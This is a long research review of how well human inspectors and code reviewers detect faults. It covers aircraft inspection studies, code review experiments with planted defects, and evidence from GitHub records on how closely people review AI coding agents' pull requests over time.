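Inspectors can still miss faults when a method makes them easier to see. In liquid penetrant testing, inspectors apply a liquid that seeps into surface cracks and makes them show up. This is one of the most sensitive methods for finding such cracks, but See and colleagues cite studies in which detection was only around 50%.

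### Search and decision

Drury, an engineer who also worked on the FAA's tests, models inspection as a search followed by a decision. The inspector first has to locate something that might be a fault and then has to judge it against a standard. Drury and Dempsey, in *Human Factors and Ergonomics/Audits*, list three other stages (setting up, getting to the item and acting on the decision) but regard search and decision as the most prone to error. A catch requires success at both:

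detection rate = share of faults located × share of located faults judged faulty

According to See and colleagues, a model of this kind fitted airport baggage screening data well, with correlations above 0.8 between predicted and observed results in 10 of 11 data sets.

The FAA's researchers used video of the panel task to separate search from decision. They counted a rivet as located if the inspector paused at it and moved the torch or their head to get a better view, and they counted a search failure if the inspector moved on from a cracked rivet without pausing. The 11 inspectors with usable video located between 44% and 69% of the cracked rivets, with an average of 52%, and correctly judged an average of 84% of those they located. Judging every located rivet correctly would therefore have raised detection only to about 52%, while locating every cracked rivet could have raised it to about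 84%.

One inspector reported 73 of the 117 panel cracks and made 40 false alarms, while another reported 69 cracks and made only two false alarms. In the video, both reported every cracked rivet that they stopped to examine. Of the sound rivets that they stopped to examine, the first inspector reported all and the second reported none. The first inspector's looser criterion for reporting a crack therefore gained very little, because it couldn't help with cracks that the inspector never located.

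Search fails so often partly because the eye takes in detail from only a small area at a time. Covering a whole item takes many separate glances, and inspectors have to decide for themselves when they have looked enough. Drury and Dempsey describe models in which the glances follow a system, fall at random or do something in between. In a purely random search, the share of faults located by time t is

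1 − e^(−t/T)

where T is the average time needed to find a fault. If a certain amount of time is enough to find half of the faults, twice as much finds 75% and three times as much finds 87.5%. The rest of the effort goes on places that the inspector has already checked. A perfectly systematic inspector who had found half the faults would find all of them in twice the time. In practice, the FAA's researchers saw inspectors with a clear system lose their place after stopping to record an obvious flaw.

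Finding one fault can also stop people from finding the next. All 12 inspectors reported a frame on the 737 that had broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches above the break. At least one of the others had stopped looking on purpose, because mechanics would have to repair the whole frame anyway. Expectations can also narrow a search. One inspector knew from experience where a crack should be and searched that spot with a magnifying glass, but missed a crack an inch and a half long three inches away. Even so, the FAA's researchers concluded that knowing an aircraft's usual weak points helps more than it harms.

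Drury and Dempsey estimate that visual inspectors locate only about 50% of defects, which agrees with the panel task. That task may exaggerate search failures, however, because an inspector who saw a crack and dismissed it without pausing would count as never having located it. Inspectors can also fail mainly at deciding whether what they see is a defect. The worst performer on the panels located about as many cracked rivets as most of the others but reported fewer than half of them. On the most obvious flaws in the aircraft, the same person was one of the best, missing only one of 13. The researchers suspect that the artificial cracks did not look the way this inspector expected.

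Pressure also affects inspectors' decisions. Drury and Dempsey recall a factory whose customer would find a defect in any shipment it could not use immediately, for example during a strike, and return it. When the customer needed the goods again, the factory repackaged the same shipments and often received compliments on their improved quality.

### Pace and session length

According to See and colleagues, inspectors miss defects when they have too little time and raise false alarms when they have too much. They repeat a recommendation, from a 2002 work by Bainbridge, to limit continuous inspection to two hours so that performance doesn't decline, but they give no miss rates for sessions of different lengths. In Mackworth's laboratory, performance fell most steeply in the first half-hour, so a two-hour limit would not have prevented that drop. But inspectors who move around an aircraft and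 set their own pace may tire differently from Mackworth's subjects, who watched a clock.

There is little evidence from the field. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) reported on a study by Thackray of people inspecting rivets, in which differences in error rates were perhaps too small to be useful for predicting fatigue. Sanquist and Harrison describe a case in which analysts missed a flaw at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in 2012, and a review of the recorded data revealed it the following year. The analysts had worked long hours in a cramped, noisy space, which may have contributed to the miss, but an investigation also judged the flaw hard to detect.

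Sanquist and Harrison report that doctors who are interrupted while reading an image tend to spend less time on it when they return, and that more discrepancies follow. To guard against this, one of the seven ultrasound specialists they interviewed started the whole set of data again after any interruption.

Working slowly does not guarantee accuracy. The fastest of the FAA's inspectors finished all ten tasks in seven and a half hours, while the slowest would have needed almost 14. Inspectors who were slower across all the tasks tended to find more cracked tie-clips (a rank correlation of 0.77). The correlation was weaker for time spent on the task that included the tie-clips (0.44, not statistically significant), and time spent on the panels did not predict performance on them. The three inspectors who did best on the tie-clips had also inspected this type of aircraft most recently. Slow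 work may therefore be a sign of a careful or knowledgeable inspector, in which case making other inspectors slow down would help less than the 0.77 correlation suggests.

### Differences between inspectors

Inspectors differ so much that an average miss rate poorly predicts how any one of them will perform. On the FAA's panels, the crack length at which an inspector reached 90% detection was between 0.16 and 0.36 inches for 11 of the 12 inspectors, but 0.91 inches for the twelfth. Wenner and Spencer's later study, *The impact of instructions on aircraft visual inspection performance*, also found wide variation in time, reports and detections among 42 inspectors on a 737.

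Performance on the tie-clips was not significantly correlated with performance on the panels, so selecting the people who do best on one task may not identify the best people for another. A person's own judgment is also not fully stable. The early radiology studies that Sanquist and Harrison describe found 20% disagreement when the same radiologist read the images again, and 30% disagreement between radiologists on the same cases.

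The largest effort to find a test that predicts who will be good at inspection was in airport screening. In See and colleagues, Speed describes seven studies in which more than 1,000 US screening officers at ten airports searched X-ray images of mock bags on a copy of the real system. The researchers tried tests of eyesight, general intelligence, mental rotation and visual search, including a search for a T among Ls. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variance in accuracy, so the correlation between any single test and accuracy was at most 0.2. In Peltier and Becker's laboratory study, short tests predicted accuracy on rare targets far better. Tests that predict performance on a similar laboratory task may be of little use for choosing people for a real job.

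Experience helped somewhat in the FAA's tests. The three people with the most years in aviation were among the best on the aircraft tasks. But in a separate experiment, 12 qualified inspectors and a group of 12 mechanics and other maintenance workers searched some of the same panels, and the inspectors found 50% of the cracks while the other group found 45%.

Feedback has produced a larger improvement. In *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density*, Drury and Addison (1973) analysed ten months of records from a group of glass inspectors. After 12 weeks the inspectors began to receive faster feedback, and the percentage of faults they missed fell by half. Drury and Addison attributed this to higher sensitivity. Drury and Dempsey later used the study as an example of applying signal detection theory to the whole of inspection, which mixes failures of search with wrong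 decisions. Faster feedback may therefore have improved the inspectors' search. Other changes at the factory may also have contributed, since the records compare one group before and after the change in feedback.

### Reading text and code

Drury and Dempsey's definition of "search" includes procedural search, in which an inspector works through a list of things to examine, as a pilot does before a flight. They also count reviews of designs and audits of records as inspection. Someone approving a one-line command has little to search by eye, so the limits of peripheral vision and lighting hardly apply, but they have a similar list to work through, even if it is unwritten: which folder the command affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether this is the right moment to run it. A reviewer who reads every word but never considers the folder has failed at search in this sense, and being stricter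 about what to approve would not help.

Inspecting recorded data is closer to reviewing text than inspecting a fuselage is, and the balance between search and decision may differ between the two kinds of inspection. Sanquist and Harrison report that about 42% of errors in reading medical images are failures to perceive an abnormality. The rest are errors of judgment, such as relying too much on an earlier report, though this group also includes ending a search too soon. At the Palisades nuclear plant, a crack grew for 12 years while it was visible in the ultrasound data. Analysts took it for a harmless effect of the part's shape because earlier reports had described it that way and because they believed cracks could not form on the inner surface. Each time, they compared the new data only with the most recent inspection, which hid how much the crack had grown.

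The miss rates themselves, like those from letter searches, do not transfer to code. An inspector can check a crack against a standard, but whether a command is faulty may depend on what the user wanted. The inspectors also knew that researchers were watching. Faults were common in these tests, with cracks in nearly a quarter of the tie-clips, and work with very few faults could be harder. An inspector missed a crack in the titanium hub of an engine that later failed in an accident at Pensacola, Florida. According to Drury and Dempsey, this inspector had years of experience but had never come across a crack in such a hub.

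## Code review experiments with planted defects

In code review, a programmer reads someone else's proposed change to a program. The author submits the change as a pull request, a set of edits to one or more files. The reviewer comments on particular lines and then approves the change or asks for corrections. Code review is more like checking an AI agent's steps than rivet inspection is, because the reviewer has to work out what the code will do when it runs.

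Comments from ordinary reviews do not show how many faults the reviewers missed, and most comments are not about faults in the program's behaviour. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cite a classification by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which 77% of the issues that reviewers raised concerned documentation, structure and other things that make code harder to maintain, and 23% concerned what the program did.

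Planted defects let researchers measure the true detection rate, but code review experiments report mistaken comments only as a count, if at all, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate or d′ from them.

### A request to look for security problems

One added instruction had a larger effect than anything else researchers have tried in these experiments. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) recruited 150 people online, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered new users for a website. The code had two security flaws. When a database query failed, the program copied the query, including the user's details, to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

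Of the 33 people who received no special instructions, one noticed the log file (3%) and seven noticed MD5 (21%). Another 41 people were told that the researchers were interested in security problems and were given a definition of a software vulnerability. Of these, 19 noticed the log file (46%) and 25 noticed MD5 (61%).

Of the 117 reviewers given a security instruction, 84 (72%) found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the 33 uninstructed reviewers (24%). The instructed reviewers were therefore about three times as likely to find a flaw. Braz and colleagues describe the instruction as making detection eight times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

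The instruction didn't mention MD5 or log files, so it can't have given people knowledge they lacked. It changed what they looked for. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the log file most often said they had been concentrating on something other than security, such as the code's structure. In Drury's terms this is a failure of search, even though all the code was on one page. The instruction may also have loosened people's criterion for reporting a problem, but the experiment can't separate the two effects without a count of mistaken security warnings.

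Adding a checklist to the security instruction did not measurably improve detection. One group of 35 people received the instruction and a list of 22 questions, and another group of 41 received the instruction and seven questions, all relevant to the code. Both lists included questions that pointed to the two flaws. In both groups 46% noticed the log file flaw, while 57% of those with the long list and 68% of those with the short one noticed the MD5 flaw. None of these rates differed significantly from those with the instruction alone, but with about 40 people per group, the study could have missed a real gain of 10 or even 20 percentage points.

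The participants' explanations suggest why a checklist might not help. A few ignored it or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions. One person who had a checklist missed the flaw after deciding that MD5 was a good choice, so a question about whether the method was strong enough would not have helped them.

The experiment does not show how the security instruction would affect detection of other faults, because the code contained only the two flaws. In laboratory search tasks, people who saw probes of one target got better at finding only that target, so a reviewer told to look for security problems might overlook an ordinary mistake in a calculation.

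The detection rate was similarly low in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), where only two of 14 participants coding with an AI assistant caught security flaws that nobody had mentioned to them. One saw that the assistant's code took a user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any more security concerns.

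### Splitting a change into parts

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled experiment that tested a modest version of the idea that people judge small pieces better. In it, 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed about 100 lines of edits across seven files of a simple arcade game. The edits had two unrelated purposes: to give one of the game's enemies a new behavior and to move code that all the enemies used into one shared place.

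The researchers planted three faults that made the game work incorrectly. Half the participants received all the edits in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each purpose.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) |
| Mistaken reports of faults | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
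| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

Only the difference in mistaken reports was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to show that splitting leaves detection unchanged. Judging by the averages and the spread in each group, the true effect on detection could be anything from a loss of about 26 percentage points to a gain of about 12. There is no sign of a large gain. Of the 28 reviewers, 27 missed the same one of the three faults.

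Screen recordings showed how people moved through the code. In the group with one pull request, the most productive approach was to work out the purpose of the edits and then immediately judge whether they were correct. This led to eight catches but also to three of the six mistaken reports. People with two pull requests more often opened related files first, to see what else used the edited code. All but three of them did this repeatedly, following connections from file to file.

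This probably explains the drop in mistaken reports. One reviewer of the combined change complained that only one part of the program used a certain method, but opening the other files would have shown that several others used it too. If that explanation is right, the benefit came from looking outside the code under review, and an approval prompt that shows a command without context would remove that benefit.

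Di Biase and colleagues describe an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues in which reviewers who spent too little time reading through the whole program before studying the details took longer to find faults. Someone who receives an agent's work one step at a time can't read the whole of it first.

Splitting code into two coherent parts is also very different from splitting it into thousands of steps. Each part still contained a complete idea, which a person could compare with its purpose. Cutting further would eventually separate lines that make sense only together, and the experiment did not test pieces nearly that small.

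### What reviewers read first

Most review tools list the files in a pull request alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether file order matters. They gave 106 people five short Java files to review, with one fault in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for about half the participants.

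One fault was an overlooked case. According to the program's documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a discount, but the code gave none to level 2. When this file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found the fault, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The paper's headline figure of a 64% reduction refers to the odds of finding the fault.

The other fault was a missing "break", an instruction that stops the program from running on into the next case. Without it, the program doubled the shipping cost for British customers. 52% of reviewers found the fault when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

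The five files totalled at most about 300 lines, so scrutiny can decline even within a single short review. Most participants did not notice the decline, and nearly three-quarters said the position of the overlooked case made no difference to whether they found it.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention declines as they move down the list of files, or that earlier files fill up their working memory, which holds information during a task. They cite research by Baum and colleagues in which people with more working memory were better at finding faults that involve several places in the code. The link was weak for faults in a single place. Neither explanation shows why position had a clear effect for only one of the two faults.

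The pattern in real projects is much weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) found that 56.7% of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position.

Reading order can also affect which kinds of fault people find. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) studied the practice of reading a program's tests, the code that runs it and checks its results, before the program. The experiment involved 93 developers, and the analysis covers 154 reviews by 92 of them. Some saw the tests first, some the program first, and some only the program.

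| | Tests first | Program first | Program only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the program | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Bugs found in the tests | 40% | 17% | n/a |
| Maintenance problems found in the program | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Average review time | 7m 11s | 6m 27s | 5m 29s |

Reviewers who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in them, but fewer than half as many maintenance problems in the program. Review times did not differ significantly, so these reviewers seem to have shifted effort from the program to the tests without increasing their total effort. In an accompanying survey, one developer said that reviewers get "more sloppy" the longer they go on, and preferred to review the program while still careful.

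Developers who saw only the program had less to read than the others but caught no more of its bugs. Like the experiment on splitting changes, this result gives little support to the idea that showing reviewers less will by itself help them find more defects.

### Checking code that an AI agent wrote

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and contained a silent defect in the remaining two. The silent defects broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

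Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Very few people approved the work without reading it. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

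A billing task shows why generic checks fail. The agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would seem sensible, but the code would pass it. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect because the total should be zero, but a reviewer would have to suspect a problem with refunds to choose that test.

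In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers to flag whatever they felt unsure about would therefore have caught few of these misses. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaufman and colleagues, which also found that programmers can be confident while misjudging AI-written code.

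Time was a better guide to whether people caught the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on fixing it. Counting keystrokes to measure diligence would not have identified the people who caught it, because they spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably while reading or thinking.

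After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect traps in the rest. Practice and a lower threshold for suspicion may also have helped. The main results do not include how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so it is unclear whether those mistakes also increased.

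A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases come from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, people working with an agent that is usually right would lose the extra attention almost immediately after each failure.

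Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code seems to change how they read it only a little. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% in the more complex passages, but their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score detection, so it is unclear whether looking longer helped participants find them. Participants may have looked longer partly because each label showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, which 14 of them used in their review.

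### Adding comments from an AI reviewer

Models that write code can also review it, and a person can then start from the model's comments. Tufano and colleagues tested this with 29 developers, who reviewed small Java or Python programs containing 48 planted issues, from needlessly complicated code to errors of logic. In a third of the 72 reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, a model several generations older than those in use in late 2026. In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written themselves, listing every planted issue, and passed off as the work of an AI.

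People working alone found a median of 50% of the planted issues. People who started from GPT-4's review also ended with 50%, although that review already listed 42% of the issues on average. If they had found half of the issues missing from it, the total would have been about 71%.

GPT-4 may have found the easy issues and left the hard ones, but its review also seems to have drawn people's attention away from the rest of the program. People with GPT-4's help mostly commented on the lines it had marked, and between them they covered 371 distinct lines. The comments of people working alone varied more in location and covered 484.

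Giving reviewers an AI's review could therefore make different reviewers miss the same faults. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, but their experiment did not test this.

Someone else's comment doesn't always narrow a reviewer's search. In another experiment by Spadini and others, which Fregnan and colleagues describe, reviewers first saw one comment that pointed out a bug. The comment reminded them of a kind of bug they would not usually look for, and they did not overlook other kinds. A full review may look more like finished work than one comment does.

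Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. This doesn't necessarily show over-reliance, because many of the comments were correct but trivial. Two outside developers gave GPT-4's additional issues an average of 1.6 on a three-point severity scale, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. To measure over-reliance directly, the researchers would have needed to plant false comments in the AI's review and count how many of them the developers kept. False comments are common in practice. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), a study of developers' responses to the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, 35.8% of the issues that CodeRabbit raised were false positives.

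Reviewers who were given the complete list of issues usually reported 100% of them, but that score mostly reflects the completeness of the list. They saved no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code, and they were no more confident than reviewers working alone.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of newer AI reviewers, still cites the GPT-4 experiment as a warning against trusting AI too much. Today's models would probably list more of the planted issues, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that people given a better list would add more issues they found themselves.

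### Why the detection rates differ so much

| Study | Planted fault | Conditions | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | User details in an error log | No instruction; asked to look for security problems | 3%; 46% |
| Braz and colleagues | Weak password protection | No instruction; asked to look for security problems | 21%; 61% |
| Di Biase and colleagues | Faults in a game | One pull request; two | 48%; 40% |
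| Fregnan and colleagues | Overlooked case | First file; last file | 61%; 36% |
| Fregnan and colleagues | Missing "break" | First file; last file | 52%; 43% |
| Spadini and colleagues | Bugs in the program | Tests first; program first | 28%; 33% |
| Spadini and colleagues | Bugs in the tests | Tests first; program first | 40%; 17% |
| Tufano and colleagues | Mixed issues | Alone; with GPT-4's review | 50%; 50% (medians) |
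| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in an agent's code | Before seeing results; after | 28%; 51% (found and fixed) |

Much of the variation comes from differences between the faults. The same 33 uninstructed reviewers were seven times as likely to notice the MD5 fault as the log file fault. In the experiment with the coding agent, success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Finding some faults requires specific knowledge, while finding others requires comparing the code with its documentation or choosing a good test. The average detection rate therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers included.

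Researchers also choose faults of middling difficulty. If everyone or no one finds a fault, an experiment can't show whether an instruction or a different file order matters. Braz and colleagues used pilot runs to see how often people found their two flaws, and Tufano and colleagues avoided issues that were very easy to detect. Detection rates near 50% are therefore partly a result of the design. The experiments are a better guide to how much a condition changes detection than to the share of real faults that reviewers miss.

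Most of the rates are per fault, but a reviewer who finds one fault will normally send back the whole change. In the experiment on file order, each of the two faults was missed by about half the reviewers, but 72% found at least one, which was enough to reject the change. When a small step contains only one fault, a reviewer who misses it has no other fault to find.

The participants' motivation may have raised or lowered the rates. Of the 522 people who opened the online security experiment, 357 gave up before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious. But nothing depended on the result, and one participant in the coding-agent experiment admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

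Faults were far more common in all these experiments than they are likely to be in a long run of small steps. Spadini and colleagues planted more bugs than real code would contain, because with fewer they would have needed many more participants. Two-thirds of the coding agent's tasks contained a defect. The laboratory results on rare targets suggest that reviewers would miss a larger share of faults if faults were scarce, but none of these experiments varied how common they were. No participant reviewed more than a handful of changes.

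## Records of real code review

Projects hosted on sites such as GitHub keep a record of who looked at each pull request, what they wrote, whether they approved it and how long it waited. Most also keep a list of bugs reported later. Researchers can use these records to study tens of thousands of reviews done as part of normal work, but a change in any measure drawn from them has more than one possible cause.

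| Change in the records | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| More approvals | Better code, or less careful reviewers |
| Fewer comments | Fewer problems to raise, or less reading |
| A longer time before the review | Slower reading, or a longer queue |
| More bugs found later | More missed faults, more faults to begin with, or more people looking for them |

Faults that nobody ever finds appear in none of these records.

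### Tracing bugs back to reviews

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, requires at least one reviewer to approve each proposed change, or patch. In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues studied 28,127 reviews of patches that entered Mozilla's main code in 2013. They concluded that 54% of the reviews had missed a bug.

The researchers found the missed bugs with SZZ, an algorithm that works backwards from repairs. Suppose a reviewer approves a patch in March that contains a faulty date calculation, and a programmer corrects the line in June. SZZ lists the lines that the June repair deleted or replaced, finds the earlier patch that last changed them, and marks that patch as the source of the bug, unless the patch entered the code after someone reported the bug. The March review then counts as having missed a bug.

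SZZ can wrongly trace a bug to a sound patch. Mozilla's tracking system holds both feature requests and bug reports, and the researchers could not separate them, so they treated every later change as a repair. If a programmer rewrote a good line to add a feature, the review of the original line counted as a failure. This could have inflated the 54% considerably, and the study gives no estimate of how much. The researchers checked the results for 100 randomly chosen changes by hand and found that 39 of the 429 results (9%) concerned only formatting, comments or blank lines.

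SZZ also misses some real bugs. It ignores lines that a repair adds, so it can't trace a bug that was repaired just by adding a forgotten check. The researchers searched for repairs up to six months after the end of 2013, which leaves out bugs that took longer to surface. Earlier studies of Mozilla put the share of patches that introduced bugs at 30% and 42%.

Even an exact figure would give only the share of approved patches that were faulty. Calculating the miss rate would also require a count of the faulty patches that reviewers stopped. If they stopped 54 for every 54 they let through, the miss rate would be 50%. If they stopped only six, it would be 90%.

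The study is more useful for comparing reviews with one another. In the models for Mozilla as a whole, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms, a patch ten times as large was about 23 percentage points more likely to lead to a bug. A reviewer with ten requests waiting was about four points more likely to miss a bug than a reviewer with none, and a reviewer with ten times as many past reviews was about three points less likely to miss one. When Mozilla's rules required an extra review by one of about 30 senior people, the chance of a bug was about 14 points lower. These models explain less than a fifth of the variation, so most of the difference between good and bad reviews comes from other factors.

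A larger patch has more lines that could contain a mistake and more lines that a later change could touch, so the figure for patch size does not show that large patches exhaust reviewers. The effect of the queue is smaller but harder to attribute to the patch itself, because the number of other requests waiting has no obvious influence on the patch.

Patches that more people discussed were less likely to lead to bugs, but bugs were more likely when the reviewer personally wrote more comments. Kononenko and colleagues suggest that reviewers write more when a patch already worries them. Many comments may therefore indicate poor code as much as careful review.

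### What reviewers comment on

Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford report in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015) that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft point to a possible defect. At least half concern how easy the code will be to maintain, which agrees with the classification Tufano and colleagues cite.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a reply on the software blog Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments about defects has no bearing on the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose a program has ten bugs. If a reviewer finds all ten and also makes 57 remarks about naming and layout, 15% of their comments are about bugs. The percentage is about the same for a reviewer who finds one bug and makes six other remarks.

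The reply also points out that 15% of comments could be spread over many reviews. If reviews averaged four comments and the defects fell among them at random, nearly half of the reviews would report at least one possible defect. (The blog puts it at more than half.) The reply's own evidence that review works is not much better, because it too leaves out how many defects reviewers overlooked. It cites a 2010 book for the claim that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes in the first hour of the day's reviewing, as long as they read fewer than about 50 lines in that time.

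Czerwonka and colleagues also report that code authors judged 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the program before. The figure was about 67% by the reviewer's third review of the same part, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. Larger reviews had a smaller share of useful comments, but the decline was noticeable only at 20 or more changed files.

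Familiarity with the code therefore seems to matter a great deal, and reviewers seem to gain it quickly. But a useful comment may be about something as minor as a badly chosen name, and these figures don't change when a reviewer misses a serious bug and writes nothing.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI agents' code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people examine AI agents' work less closely as they see more of it, a weakening response that psychologists call habituation. They used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin, submitted to popular GitHub projects. They followed the 400 people who reviewed at least ten of these pull requests over about seven months of 2025. Together these people wrote 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each.

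| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 | First and last tenth |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second half |

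The approval rates look low because more than half of these reviews were comments without a verdict, which GitHub also allows.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. This rise is smaller than the one between tenths, but the comparison is safer. For the tenths, Yu and colleagues pooled everyone's reviews and ordered them by their place in each person's sequence. Unless they adjusted for how many reviews each person wrote, the last tenth came mostly from the heaviest reviewers. Individually, 52% of people became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

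The change does not appear to come from reviewers becoming more lenient towards everybody. The researchers also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time for agents' work and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people's work had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' work. These are monthly rates for whole groups of reviewers, so they don't track individuals. The agents' pull requests also did not get smaller, a change that could have made them easier to approve.

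The result depends heavily on one agent. For Copilot, with 241 repeat reviewers, approvals rose by 9.1 points between halves (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the changes were small enough to be due to chance, though these agents had far fewer repeat reviewers.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more, a growing backlog may have pushed them to approve more, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

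This argument treats the number of comments as a measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code, but that number also depends on how many problems the code has. If the agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would comment less and approve more, so both changes would appear in the same people. Requests for changes could likewise have halved because the agents made half as many mistakes and reviewers caught the same share of them, or because the agents made as many mistakes as before and reviewers caught half the share they used to.

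Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they accept that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. The agents quite likely did improve, because the developers of the four main ones updated them during 2025.

One of their analyses does count against steady improvement in the agents as the whole explanation. For each reviewer, they estimated the separate effects of the date and the number of reviews already done. Approval tended to rise with the number of reviews, while the date made little difference. If better agents fully explained the rise, the date should have mattered more. But the date and the number of reviews increase together for any one person, and 17 reviews are few for separating their effects. Practice might also improve the code itself, because people with more experience of an agent may give it clearer instructions.

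The longer time to review doesn't settle the question either, because it is measured from the opening of the pull request to the submission of the review and so includes the time the request spent waiting. Yu and colleagues think requests waited longer and people then spent less time reading them, but they could not measure reading time.

They recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody sees too much of an agent's work, and giving long runs of approvals a second look. Rotation may make reviews less useful, though, since in Microsoft's data people who were new to a part of a program made fewer useful comments on it.

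In surveys, reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code than of human-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about both kinds of pull request. About 65% said they start with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If still unsure about a change, 44% would block it when an AI wrote it and 19% when a person did. These answers don't contradict the records, because people can start with little trust and relax later, as the approval rates of January and June 2025 would suggest. Respondents may also be describing the review they think they ought to do.

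### Whether anyone reviews the work

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev had no review. This figure reflects differences between projects more than how agents were treated. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's went unreviewed, and a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each.

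The content of people's comments differed much more. In those projects, about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% of human comments on people's work. A count of comments on agents' work therefore includes instructions as well as criticism, which is another reason to be cautious about the fall in comments that Yu and colleagues found.

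In more recent data, people review more of the agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full history of 2,860 GitHub projects for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. The share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for human-written ones stayed at about 14%.

Agarwal and colleagues describe this trend as the opposite of habituation. But their figure measures whether anyone reviewed the work, while Yu and colleagues looked at what reviewers decided. Both trends could be real, with more of the work getting a review and each review being more cursory.

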